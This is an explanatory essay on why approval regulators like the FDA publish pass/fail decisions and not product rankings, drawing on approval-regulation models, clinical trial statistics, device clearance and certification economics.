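# Why approval-based regulation rarely produces comparative rankings of products

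## What a pass tells you, and what a ranking would add

Under approval-based regulation, a firm may not sell a product until a regulator has examined test results and given permission. Most countries regulate prescription drugs this way, and many apply similar rules to medical devices, construction on sensitive land, and professions such as medicine. The regulator's public decision is usually a yes or a no. Regulators seldom rank the products they approve, even though each decision rests on measurements that might seem to support a ranking.

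### Tests joined to a veto

The best-known regulator of this type is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its experts review the laboratory, animal and human tests that a drug's manufacturer has carried out, and an approval means they found that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use. Many other products, such as cosmetics and dietary supplements, generally need no approval in the United States.

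The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and several co-authors have developed a definition of approval regimes over two decades. *A Theory of Approval Regulation* (Carpenter and Ting, 2004) starts from the burden of proof. The firm must make an empirical case to a regulator who has discretion to refuse it. Under ordinary rules of market entry, an entrepreneur who pays the fee and completes the paperwork can usually expect to get in, but a drug maker can complete every trial and still be refused. Carpenter and Ting find the same arrangement in the licensing of physicians and barbers, and in permits to build on wetlands.

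Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, divide the regulator's authority into two powers. It can compel firms to experiment before they enter the market, and it can veto entry or withdraw a product later. The compulsory experiment, whose results inform the regulator's decision, distinguishes approval regulation from the many other kinds of entry rule that include a veto. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether such a regime would suit advanced AI models, and they include both powers in their definition. The regulator requires tests and uses the data to decide whether the firm may take a further step, such as releasing the product.

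Carpenter and his co-authors also put the arrangement into a small mathematical model, in which comparison between products plays no part. Call the product's quality x. Neither the firm nor the regulator knows x exactly. Each has an estimate, and every experiment moves it up or down. If the regulator approves, the firm gains x, less what it spent on experiments and on the application, and the regulator gains x − k, where k is the standard on which she insists. If she refuses, her gain is zero. In the simplest version, which Carpenter and Ting use as a benchmark, the regulator knows everything the firm knows and can run the experiments herself. She then approves whenever

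E[x | results so far] ≥ k,

that is, whenever the quality she expects, given the results, is at least k.

Suppose k is 0.32 and a product starts with a record equivalent to 3 successes in 10 trials, which gives an estimate of 0.30. One more success raises the record to 4 in 11, or 0.36, and the product passes. A weaker product that starts with 2 successes in 10 passes after two more in a row, which bring it to 4 in 12, or 0.33. The regulator has approved both products without needing to compare 0.36 with 0.33. The model therefore shows that a regulator can approve products without comparing them, but it cannot prove that real regulators ignore rival products, because it contains only one firm, a simplification that Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff acknowledge.

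A second result in the same model makes the lack of rankings more puzzling. Because the regulator's standard is higher than the firm's own, the firm runs more experiments than it would if left alone. Approval regulation therefore produces information as well as refusals. Carpenter and colleagues argue that much of its value to doctors and patients comes from this information, some of which reaches them through labels and warnings. The regulator ends up with measurements on each product and has to choose how much to publish and in what form.

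### One measurement, four reports

For example, four products of the same kind might score 91, 84, 83 and 62 on a scale from 0 to 100. The threshold for passing is 80. The test has an error of 3 points either way, so the true score of the product that got 84 may be anywhere from 81 to 87.

A regulator can report these results in four ways. It can announce only whether each product passed or failed. It can publish a grade for a range of scores, such as A for 90 and above, B for the eighties, C for the seventies and D for anything lower. It can publish the score itself. Or it can rank the products from best to worst.

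| Score | Range allowing for error | Pass or fail | Grade | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 88 to 94 | Pass | A | 1 |
| 84 | 81 to 87 | Pass | B | 2 |
| 83 | 80 to 86 | Pass | B | 3 |
| 62 | 59 to 65 | Fail | D | 4 |

A buyer who sees only passes and fails learns that three products reached 80 and one did not. That may be enough for someone who mainly wants to avoid a bad product, but it doesn't help in choosing among the three that passed. The verdicts are secure against measurement error, since the product that scored 83 could be no worse than 80 and the one that scored 62 no better than 65. This is partly luck, because a pass with a score of 81 would have been open to doubt.

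Letter grades let the buyer identify the top product, and they give the products that scored 84 and 83 the same grade, which is appropriate because the test is too coarse to separate them. But grades can mislead near the cutoffs. The product with the A may have a true score of 88, which would earn a B. Grades hide differences between products within the same band and exaggerate differences between products on either side of a cutoff, and a pass mark does the same.

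Scores carry the most information. A buyer who has them and knows the threshold can work out all the other columns and judge whether a seven-point lead is worth a higher price. But an 84 beside an 83 looks like a real difference unless the margin of error is printed too.

The ranking keeps only the order of the products. The gaps between successive products are 7, 1 and 21 points, but each appears as one place. A buyer with only the ranking cannot tell that the fourth product failed or that the third passed. The order of the second and third is also not much better than a guess. If the 3 points mark a 95% interval, and the errors follow the usual bell curve and are unrelated to each other, the probability that the product that scored 84 is truly better than the one that scored 83 is about 68%. The same calculation gives more than 99.9% for the 91 over the 84. The ranking shows both differences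 as one place, which makes the 84 look clearly better than the 83 even though the test did not find a clear difference.

This happens with real data too. In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses fertility clinics and publishes a live birth rate for each, adjusted for the mix of patients. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (1998), Marshall and Spiegelhalter examined how far those rates could support a ranking of 52 clinics. They drew a plausible true rate for each clinic from the range around its published figure, ranked the clinics on the draws, and repeated this 10,000 times. They illustrate the method with three imaginary clinics with success rates of 4%, 5% and 6%, and intervals of 3 to 5%, 3 to 7% and 3 to 10%. The 6% clinic ranked first in only 70% of the draws, and the 4% clinic ranked first in 9%.

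The uncertainty was large among the real clinics. Bourne Hall ranked 25th from the bottom based on 1,315 treatments, a large sample for the field, yet the 95% interval for its true rank ran from 15th to 36th. Southmead General ranked sixth from the top, but based on only 82 treatments, and Marshall and Spiegelhalter could not confidently place it even in the top half. Sheffield Fertility Centre dropped 22 places in a year after its birth rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, a fall that chance alone could explain.

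The ranks contained some information. The order in one year correlated with the order in the next at 0.65, and the 18 clinics whose rates differed significantly from the national average could all be placed confidently in the top or bottom half of the table. Only six could be placed confidently in the top or bottom quarter. The data could therefore support a rough sorting, but far fewer than 52 separate places.

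Statisticians have tried to build the uncertainty into the ranks themselves. Lingsma, Eijkemans and Steyerberg (2009), in *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables*, calculated an "expected rank" for each of 13 Dutch clinics, an estimate of its true place that allows for chance. The expected ranks ran from 1.4 to 11.9 instead of from 1 to 13, and clinics that had performed very similarly no longer looked a full place apart. A ranking need not mislead if its makers are willing to publish estimates like these instead of a simple numbered list. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, had already urged that comparisons of schools and hospitals take account of such uncertainty.

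### "Acceptable" and "better"

Better measurement would shrink the error, but a pass and a rank would still give different information. Whether a product passes depends on the product and the standard, while its rank depends on what else is on the list. If a fifth product arrived and scored 95, every product in the table above would move down one rank, but every pass and fail would stay the same. If the three leading products left the market instead, the product that scored 62 would rank first and still fail.

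Educational testing has names for the two readings. *Popham on the Types of Test* explains that placing a pupil at the 90th percentile, above 90% of a comparison group, is a norm-referenced interpretation. This kind of interpretation is relative, while a criterion-referenced one is absolute. The distinction matters when an examiner sets a cut-off. *Setting Standards*, a 1976 paper on tests of competence, considers a rule that passes a fixed percentage of candidates. Such a rule selects the most able of those who sat the test but does not guarantee any level of skill. The paper reserves the word "standard" for an absolute judgment.

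A safety ranking alone does not show whether a product is safe, because even the best product in a class may be unsafe. According to the FDA, there is "no such thing as a safe tobacco product", and its permission to sell one does not mean that the product is safe. A ranking of cigarettes by harm would still put one first, and a smoker could easily find that reassuring. The worst product in a class may also be safe enough. When the Federal Reserve (2026) tested how 32 large banks would fare in a severe recession, the weakest still had capital worth 6.7% of its risk-weighted assets, above the Federal Reserve's minimum of 4.5%.

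An absolute standard still depends partly on judgment. No regulated product is free of risk, as the FDA points out, and the agency accepts more risk where the potential benefit is great. Someone has to judge how much is tolerable and for what purpose. Two approved drugs may therefore have met quite different standards, so a patient cannot treat their approvals as equivalent. If both drugs treat the same illness, the patient probably wants to know which is better, and their approvals don't show which.

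### The claim and its limits

Regulators that approve products usually publish their decisions but seldom publish an official ranking of the products they have approved. Marshall and Spiegelhalter observed that the bodies responsible for such assessments generally avoided explicit ranking, while the press almost inevitably turned the same figures into league tables. A ranking may therefore have real influence even if no regulator has endorsed it.

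Some authorities do publish comparable data or compare what they regulate, so the pattern is not a general rule of secrecy or refusal to compare. The Federal Reserve publishes its stress-test results by bank, but in alphabetical order rather than as a ranking. US bank supervisors privately rate every institution on a common scale, CAMELS, which the FFIEC (2026), the council that coordinates them, has just revised. OCC's *Bulletin 2019-15* (2019), from the regulator of national banks, warns that a bank that discloses its own rating without permission may face criminal penalties. Some governments also publish comparisons where no prior approval exists. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, leaves car makers to certify their own vehicles but awards the cars up to five stars. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP); Safety Labeling* (2011) describes the ratings as a guide to "relative safety"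 and an incentive to improve on the legal minimum.

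## Drug and device trials are designed to clear a threshold

NHTSA can compare cars because it puts them through the same crash tests. Drug regulators have no common test. Each manufacturer runs its own trials on its own patients, usually against a placebo (a dummy treatment). The results may be enough to decide whether to approve the drug, but not enough to rank it against another drug for the same illness.

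### From the first trial to the label

A company generally has to apply to the FDA before testing a new drug on people in the United States. FDA staff check that the drug is reasonably safe to study in humans, and the company then gives it to progressively larger groups of volunteers. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes this sequence and adds that companies may ask the FDA for advice on trial design but need not follow it.

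After the trials, the company applies for permission to sell the drug. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section requires it to submit full reports of its investigations, along with the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The FDA then has 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, to approve the application or offer a hearing.

Approval requires "substantial evidence" that the drug is effective. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for manufacturers, quotes the statutory definition. Qualified experts must be able to conclude, from adequate and well-controlled investigations, that "the drug will have the effect it purports or is represented to have". The definition does not mention other drugs, and the manufacturer chooses the claim that its trials must support. If the proposed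 label says a drug lowers blood pressure in adults, the trials have to show that it does.

A well-controlled trial can separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as natural recovery or the patients' expectations. The FDA recognises five kinds of control: a placebo, another dose of the same drug, no treatment, an existing treatment (an "active control"), and patients from outside the trial. Beating a placebo or an active control in a randomised trial generally counts as strong evidence that the drug works. Manufacturers have an obvious reason to prefer a placebo, because a drug that works will usually beat a placebo by more than it beats another drug that works.

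To be approved, a drug must be effective and its benefits must outweigh its risks. Once the FDA approves a drug, the label becomes the main official source of information for doctors and patients. *Generating comparative evidence on new drugs and devices before approval* (Naci, Salcher-Konrad and colleagues, 2020) points out that labels do not explain what is known, or unknown, about how a new drug compares with older ones. It also cites a US survey in which almost three-quarters of clinicians believed that an approved drug must be at least comparable in effectiveness to the approved alternatives.

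The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials. In February 2026, two of its top officials announced that one would normally be enough (Al-Faruque, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, 2026), and the draft guidance followed in June. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, treats the draft as a new reading of an unchanged statute, which already allowed approval on one trial plus "confirmatory evidence".

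Under the draft, when an application relies mainly on a single trial, the FDA expects the control group to reflect current standard care, which may bring more existing drugs into trials. But a company might meet this expectation by giving every participant standard care and adding either the new drug or a placebo. Such a trial measures what the drug adds to existing treatment, not whether it could replace that treatment. The draft also allows a company to cite successful trials of other drugs in the same class as confirmatory evidence, even if no trial has compared its own drug with them.

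### The 1995 notice

In the 1990s some manufacturers complained that the FDA was going beyond the statute by expecting new drugs, and especially high-risk devices, to be more effective than products already on sale. The FDA replied in its *Statement Regarding the Demonstrations of Effectiveness of Human Drug Products and Devices* (1995) that a new drug or device need not be more effective than existing therapies, and that its maker did not necessarily have to compare it with them. For most products that treat serious illness or relieve symptoms, the usual proof was a trial against a placebo.

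The notice made exceptions where a weaker treatment could endanger patients or the public. A new therapy must be as effective as approved alternatives if the disease is life-threatening or can cause irreversible harm, as a stroke or heart attack can. The same applies to contagious diseases with serious consequences for others, such as sexually transmitted infections.

The FDA could also approve a drug that was worse on average than an existing one. Some AIDS patients could not tolerate the standard treatment for a type of pneumonia. The FDA approved atovaquone for them, although it had proved less effective than the standard treatment in a broad population. The FDA reasoned that someone who cannot take the better drug has, in effect, no alternative. A ranking of pneumonia drugs by average effectiveness would have put atovaquone below the standard treatment and misled the patients who needed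 it.

Even outside the exceptions, the FDA considers whether adequate treatments exist when it weighs a drug's benefits against its risks. In terms of Carpenter and Ting's model, a good existing drug can raise k, the standard a new drug has to meet. But a drug that just matches the existing treatment and one that is far better both pass.

### Two drugs that both pass

Suppose two companies test drugs for the same illness in separate trials, using the same 100-point symptom scale. Drug A improves patients' scores by 5.0 points more than a placebo, and Drug B improves them by 4.0 points more. Each estimate has a standard error of 1.2, which measures how much the result would typically vary by chance if the company repeated the trial.

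Dividing each effect by its standard error gives z, the number of standard errors between the result and zero. For A, z is 5.0 / 1.2 = 4.2, and for B it is 4.0 / 1.2 = 3.3. The usual threshold for a convincing trial is about 1.96, which a drug with no effect would reach only 2.5% of the time. With these standard errors, an advantage over placebo of about 2.4 points is enough, so both drugs pass easily.

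It might seem natural to conclude that A is better by a point. But the errors in the two trials combine, and the standard error of the difference is

√(1.2² + 1.2²) = 1.7.

The z-score for the comparison is therefore 1.0 / 1.7 = 0.6, far below the threshold that each drug easily passed on its own. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −2.3 to 4.3 points, so A could be much better than B, or B could be somewhat better than A. For someone with no prior reason to favour either drug, the probability that A is better is about 72%.

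A head-to-head trial would use the patients more efficiently, because nobody would take a placebo. If individual patients' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, a standard error of 1.2 corresponds to 200 patients in each group, or 800 across the two placebo trials. Splitting the same 800 patients evenly between A and B in one trial would halve the standard error of the difference, from 1.7 to 0.85, but a true difference of one point would still usually go undetected.

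The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²,

where σ is the standard deviation of patients' scores and d is the difference that the trial should detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of reaching it if the difference is real. Because d is squared, halving it multiplies the number of patients by four. The reason is that the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients, so a trial needs four times as many patients to halve it.

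| Difference to detect (points) | Patients in each group | Patients in total |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 140 | 280 |
| 2.0 | 565 | 1,130 |
| 1.0 | 2,260 | 4,520 |
| 0.5 | 9,040 | 18,080 |

A company could show that drug B beats a placebo in a trial of about 280 patients. To show that drug A beats drug B, it would need about 4,520 patients, sixteen times as many, if the true difference were one point, and more than 18,000 if it were half a point.

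These calculations also assume that the two placebo trials were comparable, which is often untrue. Random assignment makes the patients who took drug A similar to those who took the placebo in the same trial, but not to the patients in drug B's trial. If A's manufacturer enrolled sicker patients, who had more room to improve, A's one-point lead might come entirely from that difference. The companies may also have measured different things. If one measured pain after six weeks and the other measured whether patients were back at work after six months, the results are not on a common scale, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

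The FDA also warns that when a trial uses patients from outside the trial as a control group, outcomes can differ for reasons unrelated to the drug. The groups may differ in their initial health, their other treatments, when follow-up starts or how researchers record outcomes. A larger trial does not remove this bias and can make the biased comparison look very precise.

A network meta-analysis can compare drugs that have never been tested against each other. It links trials through shared treatments, such as a placebo, and estimates the relative effects of all the drugs in the network. It works only if the trials are similar enough, and many are not. Naci and colleagues report that companies submitted 71 such analyses to IQWiG, Germany's institute for assessing treatments, between 2011 and 2016, and that only 11 were valid.

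### Not much worse than an existing drug

Giving patients a placebo is sometimes unethical because it would deprive them of a treatment that prevents death or serious harm. A company can then test its drug against that treatment, but it need not try to show that its drug is better. A non-inferiority trial is meant to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a set margin, the largest loss of effectiveness that would be clinically acceptable.

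Suppose an existing antibiotic cures 80% of patients and the margin is 10 percentage points. The new drug cures 78%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 points worse to 3 points better. Since the whole interval lies within the margin, the new drug passes. If a smaller trial gave the same 78% but an interval from 12 points worse to 8 points better, the drug would fail, because a loss of more than 10 points would remain plausible. In a very large trial, the interval might run from 6 points worse to 2 points worse, and the drug would pass even though the trial had shown it to be less effective than the old one.

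Choosing the margin for a non-inferiority trial takes judgment, and FDA officials regard it as the hardest part. If the margin is too wide, a useless drug may look effective, and if it is too narrow, a useful one may fail. Researchers must also assume that the old drug worked as well as it had in the past, since the two drugs could have similar results because neither worked. Drugs for depression and anxiety often fail to beat a placebo consistently, so the FDA does not accept non-inferiority trials as proof that a new one works. Carelessness can also help a poor new drug pass. When patients in a placebo trial skip their pills, the drug looks weaker and is less likely to pass, but when patients in a non-inferiority trial skip the old drug, the two treatments look more alike.

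GAO examined 175 new drug applications from fiscal years 2002 to 2009. Forty-three included a non-inferiority trial, and about half of those were for antimicrobial drugs, such as antibiotics and antivirals. The FDA approved 18 of the 43 based mainly on their non-inferiority trials, approved 11 based on other evidence, such as superiority to a placebo, and rejected 14. Most of the margins in those 18 applications were between 5% and 20%, and the most common was 10%.

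One fear was that standards would slip from one generation of drugs to the next, which critics call "biocreep". If each new antibiotic were tested against the one before it and cured 4 percentage points fewer patients, the cure rate could fall from 80% to 68% by the third new drug, although each had stayed well within 10 points of its predecessor. GAO found no evidence that this had happened. FDA officials told GAO that later trials would most likely keep using the original comparator unless the newer drug had proved superior.

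A slightly less effective drug may still deserve approval for other reasons, such as convenience. Exjade, which removes excess iron from patients who have had many blood transfusions, is a once-daily tablet. The only other treatment available had been an infusion lasting 8 to 24 hours a day. Many patients would accept a small loss of effectiveness to avoid the infusion, but a ranking by effectiveness alone would not show them this trade-off.

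### How often new drugs face an existing one

The FDA does not generally require companies to compare a new drug with existing treatments, but many do. *Availability of Comparative Efficacy Data at the Time of Drug Approval* (Goldberg, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2011) examined the FDA's public files on 197 new drugs approved from 2000 to 2010 and found such comparisons for 100 of them, or 51%. Excluding drugs for rare diseases and for conditions with no other treatment raised the share to 70%. It was 89% for diabetes drugs but only 33% for hormones and contraceptives. The study did not assess whether the data would help a doctor choose between treatments, so 70% is probably an upper limit on the share with useful comparisons.

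Later studies point to fewer comparisons, though they measure different things. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* (Mitra-Majumdar, Gunter and colleagues, 2022) covers the 75 main trials behind 49 drugs that the FDA approved in 2020. Of these trials, 52% used a placebo or similar control, 17% used an active control and 3% used both. The remaining 28% had a historical or other external control, or no control group. The paper also cites earlier research in which the use of active comparators fell from 44% in 1995–1997 to 29% in 2015–2017. Companies seem readier to compare when they seek a new use for a drug already on the market. *Characteristics of Clinical Studies Used for US Food and Drug Administration Supplemental* approvals reports that 36% of the main trials for such uses between 2017 and 2019 had an active comparator.

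The trend is clearer in Europe. *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials* (Glaus, Herrle and colleagues, 2026) examined 321 uses of drugs that the EU had approved between 2011 and 2024. It relied on the German committee that assesses new drugs for public health insurance to judge whether each trial had used the right comparator. In 58% of cases, the manufacturer had tested the drug against an appropriate comparator in at least one group of patients. The share fell from 78% for approvals in 2011–2012 to 39% in 2023–2024, while trials with no comparison group became more common. Results varied widely even within cancer, where all eight prostate cancer drugs had an appropriate comparison but only one of 14 lymphoma drugs did. A committee in another country might have chosen different comparators, and the study left out most drugs for rare diseases, but neither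 seems likely to explain such a large fall.

Faster approval is probably part of the reason. According to Naci and colleagues, more than three-quarters of new US drugs now go through at least one programme that speeds up development or review, and trials in these programmes are less likely to include a comparator. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the number of studies behind each approval had also declined since 2016, and that from 2017 the most common number was one.

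Even a trial that includes an existing drug may not produce a comparison. *The evidence base for psychotropic drugs approved by the European Medicines Agency* covers 26 approvals of psychiatric drugs for which comparative evidence was relevant. In 21 of them, the manufacturer had not shown that the new drug was superior to an existing one. In nine of those 21, some patients in the trials had taken an existing drug under the same conditions as those taking the new one, but the regulator's public report did not compare the two. Researchers had included the existing drug to check whether the trial could detect a working drug. If a drug already known to work had failed to beat the placebo, the trial would have failed that check.

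### Devices and their predecessors

Evidence on medical devices is thinner. The riskiest devices, such as many implants, need full approval, and the 1995 notice covers them as well as drugs. Naci and colleagues report that this approval typically rests on a single clinical study, often without random assignment or a control group. Among studies supporting high-risk heart and blood-vessel devices that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2011, fewer than half included an active comparator.

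Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market by another route, called 510(k) clearance after a section of the law, which requires a comparison. The manufacturer chooses a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and must show that its own is "substantially equivalent". The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough to show equivalence.

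This procedure still produces no ranking. The manufacturer compares its device with one earlier device of its choosing (the predicate), and the FDA decides only whether the two are sufficiently alike. A device much better than its predicate gets the same clearance as one that merely matches it. Two rivals may also have used different predicates, in which case the procedure includes no comparison of them with each other or with any common device.

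Most of the AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorised, many of them programs that analyse medical scans, have come through this route. Suppose one program finds 92% of the tumours in its manufacturer's test scans and another finds 89% in a different set. A hospital cannot conclude that the first is better, because the first program's scans may have been easier or may have come from a newer machine. Someone would have to run both programs on the same scans, which substantial equivalence does not require. This should be much cheaper than a head-to-head drug trial, since any number of programs can read the same scan. However, the FDA can authorise a plan for future changes to an AI-enabled device in advance, so a hospital may end up with a different version from the one compared.

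### Should regulators require head-to-head trials?

Naci and colleagues argue that regulators should encourage many more head-to-head trials before approval, mainly because these comparisons seldom appear later. For rheumatoid arthritis, researchers have run about 200 placebo-controlled trials of biologic drugs and published more than 100 analyses that combine trial results, but good randomised comparisons between the drugs are still lacking. Once a drug is on sale, its manufacturer has little reason to risk a trial that it might lose. According to *Getting the Right Evidence After Drug Approval*, 81% of the trials that companies ran voluntarily after approval were for new or wider uses of the drug. A regulator's power to require comparisons is greatest before approval.

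The main objection concerns size and cost. Scott Gottlieb, a physician and former senior FDA official, has argued that a trial can need tens of thousands of patients to show that one of two closely matched drugs is better. CEI's *FDA Should Not Mandate Comparative Effectiveness Trials*, a commentary from a free-market advocacy group, endorses this argument and puts the average cost of each additional patient at $30,000. At that price, the 4,520-patient trial in the example above would cost about $136 million, against roughly $8 million for the 280-patient placebo trial. Recruiting so many patients would also delay access to the new drug for everyone outside the trials.

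CEI adds that average results may be a poor guide for individual patients. Patients often try several similar drugs before they find one that suits them, so a rule that kept out every drug not superior on average would leave some of them with nothing that works. Such a rule could exclude atovaquone, for example.

These are strong arguments against making superiority a condition of approval, but weaker ones against requiring a comparison. A regulator could ask for a head-to-head trial and approve the drug even if it did worse. The trial also wouldn't have to detect a one-point difference to be useful. With 400 patients, a comparison of A and B would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points. It would not separate two nearly equal drugs, but it would probably show if one was five points worse, whereas two placebo trials might not.

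As deputy commissioner of the FDA, Gottlieb told a conference that the agency did not find comparative trials "very valuable", according to FDAnews' *FDA Official*, because a drug's benefits are harder to see beside a similar treatment than beside a placebo. That is a good reason to want a placebo group if the regulator's first task is to keep useless drugs off the market. But a trial can have three groups, one for the new drug, one for an existing drug and one for the placebo. This design costs more, and it is ethical only if patients can safely go without treatment for a while. Where they can't, a head-to-head trial is easier to justify ethically, because every patient receives a treatment that researchers have reason to think works.

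A head-to-head trial can also be misleading if the comparator is poorly chosen. Naci and colleagues note that manufacturers sometimes test their drug against a low dose of a rival drug or a treatment that is not the best available. Requiring head-to-head trials would therefore achieve little unless the regulator also had a say in the comparator and its dose.

They also suggest cheaper measures. The label could state plainly when nobody has tested a product against the alternatives. Regulators could also coordinate the trials of competing drugs in advance, so that companies enrolled similar patients, followed them for similar periods and measured the same outcomes. A network meta-analysis could then combine the results more reliably. This would address mismatches between trials but not random error, because the standard error of 1.7 in the two-drug example already assumes that the trials match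 perfectly.

The FDA's attitude toward comparative data has varied. *Comparative Confusion*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, describes draft guidance in which the agency expressed a strong interest in comparative data on new opioid painkillers. The agency could not legally require such data for approval, and companies were unsure how it would treat applications without them.

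## Why a certifier that knows the scores may publish only a pass

Drug regulators often lack the evidence for a ranking, but many certifiers have comparable scores and don't publish them. To earn the Energy Star, a voluntary US label for efficient appliances, a manufacturer must have a third party measure its product's energy use, but the label shows only that the product met the standard. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) point out in *Coarse Grades* that certifiers can't be publishing only a pass to save money, because they have already taken the measurement and must do extra work to turn it into a pass. Economists have suggested several other reasons, and whether they apply to a regulator depends largely on whether firms can decline to take the test.

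### Unravelling

In theory, firms should publish their scores without any regulator. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asks whether a law requiring disclosure would add anything to a law against lying. He imagines a seller of boxes that hold 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can be vague about it but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have charged more by promising at least seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number, even when it is low and even without competitors.

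The same reasoning applies to quality scores. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If nobody publishes, every product sells for 0.5, so firms with products above 0.5 gain by publishing. The remaining products then average 0.25, so firms with products above 0.25 gain by publishing too, and so on until only firms with the very worst products don't publish. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

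If markets worked this way, buyers could compile their own rankings. But this requires disclosure to be free and easy to check, and buyers to notice when a seller is withholding something. In Grossman's example, a patient can check where a doctor trained, but the claim to be the best ulcer doctor is too vague to verify, and understanding a full account of the doctor's research might take years of medical training. A company's claim that its drug is the best in its class is similarly hard to verify unless someone has run a trial comparing the drugs.

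Buyers also have to be suspicious when they see no comparison. But most clinicians in the survey cited by Naci and colleagues took approval as a sign that a drug matched its rivals, so a company loses little by having no comparison to show them.

### When certification costs something

Harbaugh and Rasmusen drop the assumption that disclosure is free. The certifier in their model wants the public to know as much as possible, as a non-profit might. Each firm knows the quality of its product, and the certifier can measure it without error. But applying takes a firm time and trouble, which the model treats as a cost c. That cost can be considerable. For environmental labels, the 2010 Global Ecolabel Monitor reported an average wait of 4.3 months between application and award.

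Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the certifier publishes exact scores. A firm with a product of quality x earns x − c if it applies. If x is the lowest quality that anyone certifies, the uncertified products average x/2, and buyers pay that much for any of them. The firm at the margin is indifferent when

x − c = x/2, which gives x = 2c.

Unravelling stops at 2c, so only products above that quality are certified. Harbaugh and Rasmusen measure what the public still doesn't know by the average squared gap between a product's true quality and buyers' estimate of it. The gap is zero for certified products. Uncertified products make up a share 2c of the total and their quality has a variance of (2c)²/12, so the average squared gap across all products is (2c)³/12.

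Suppose the certifier announces only whether a product is above 0.5. Products that pass average 0.75 and the rest average 0.25, so a pass adds 0.5 to the price. Every firm above the mark applies as long as the cost, c, is no more than 0.5. The error is 0.5²/12, or 0.0208, for any c in that range. Without certification it would be 0.0833.

When c is 0.2, exact scores inform the public better than a bare pass. Products above 0.4 are certified, and the error with exact scores is 0.0053. When c is 0.4, only products above 0.8 are certified, that error rises to 0.0427, and a bare pass informs the public better. The two schemes inform the public equally well when c is about 0.315.

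Combining a plain pass with exact scores does better still. Harbaugh and Rasmusen call this honors grading, because schools often give most graduates the same degree and single out the top few. In the example, the certifier gives a plain pass to products between c and 2c and publishes exact scores above 2c. When c is 0.2, buyers value a pass at 0.3 and an uncertified product at 0.1. The difference just covers the cost, so products between 0.2 and 0.4 also get certified. The error falls to 0.0013, a quarter of the error with exact scores alone.

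| Cost of certification | Exact scores: share certified | Exact scores: error | Pass mark at 0.5: share certified | Pass mark at 0.5: error | Pass plus top scores: share certified | Pass plus top scores: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.0007 | 50% | 0.0208 | 90% | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.0053 | 50% | 0.0208 | 80% | 0.0013 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.0180 | 50% | 0.0208 | 70% | 0.0045 |
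| 0.4 | 20% | 0.0427 | 50% | 0.0208 | 60% | 0.0107 |

The result holds even if quality is not evenly spread. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that if certification costs anything, exact grading is never the most informative scheme, and that the best scheme is always either a bare pass or a pass plus top scores. A narrow pass band hides only small differences among a few products, but it brings into certification other products that buyers knew very little about.

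A bare pass can be the best option when good products are scarce. If the number of products falls steadily as quality rises, it is best once the cost c exceeds about 0.41. Publishing the top scores would remove the best products from the pass group and make a pass worth less, so fewer middling firms would apply. When good products are plentiful, exact grading can attract no applicants. If the number of products rises steadily with quality, nobody applies for an exact score once c exceeds one-third, but firms will still apply for a pass at costs of up to two-thirds.

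Evidence from real labels fits the theory fairly well. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries, and only five had exact grades or more than a few levels. All five compulsory labels they found had this much detail. The voluntary Energy Star shows a pass, while the EnergyGuide label, compulsory on large appliances in the United States, gives energy use and expected running cost. Five compulsory labels is a very small sample, and governments that compel firms to use a label may also care more about detail. But private reviewers and certifiers follow the same pattern. The technology site CNET, which can review a camera without the maker's permission, publishes numerical ratings. Underwriters Laboratories, a safety certifier that depends on firms taking part, typically keeps exact results confidential.

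The theory matches practice less well at the top of the scale. In the example above, the certifier should publish the best products' scores at any cost below 0.5, yet few voluntary labels do. Some organisations come close by giving separate awards to the best performers. Others use several tiers, like the LEED scheme for green buildings, which has Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum levels. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that tiers can be the most informative choice when buyers already expect more of some firms than of others. A firm with a poor reputation might seek a Silver rating when a firm with a good reputation would not.

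### Certifiers that sell the pass

A certifier may also withhold scores because doing so is more profitable. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that in a range of settings a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

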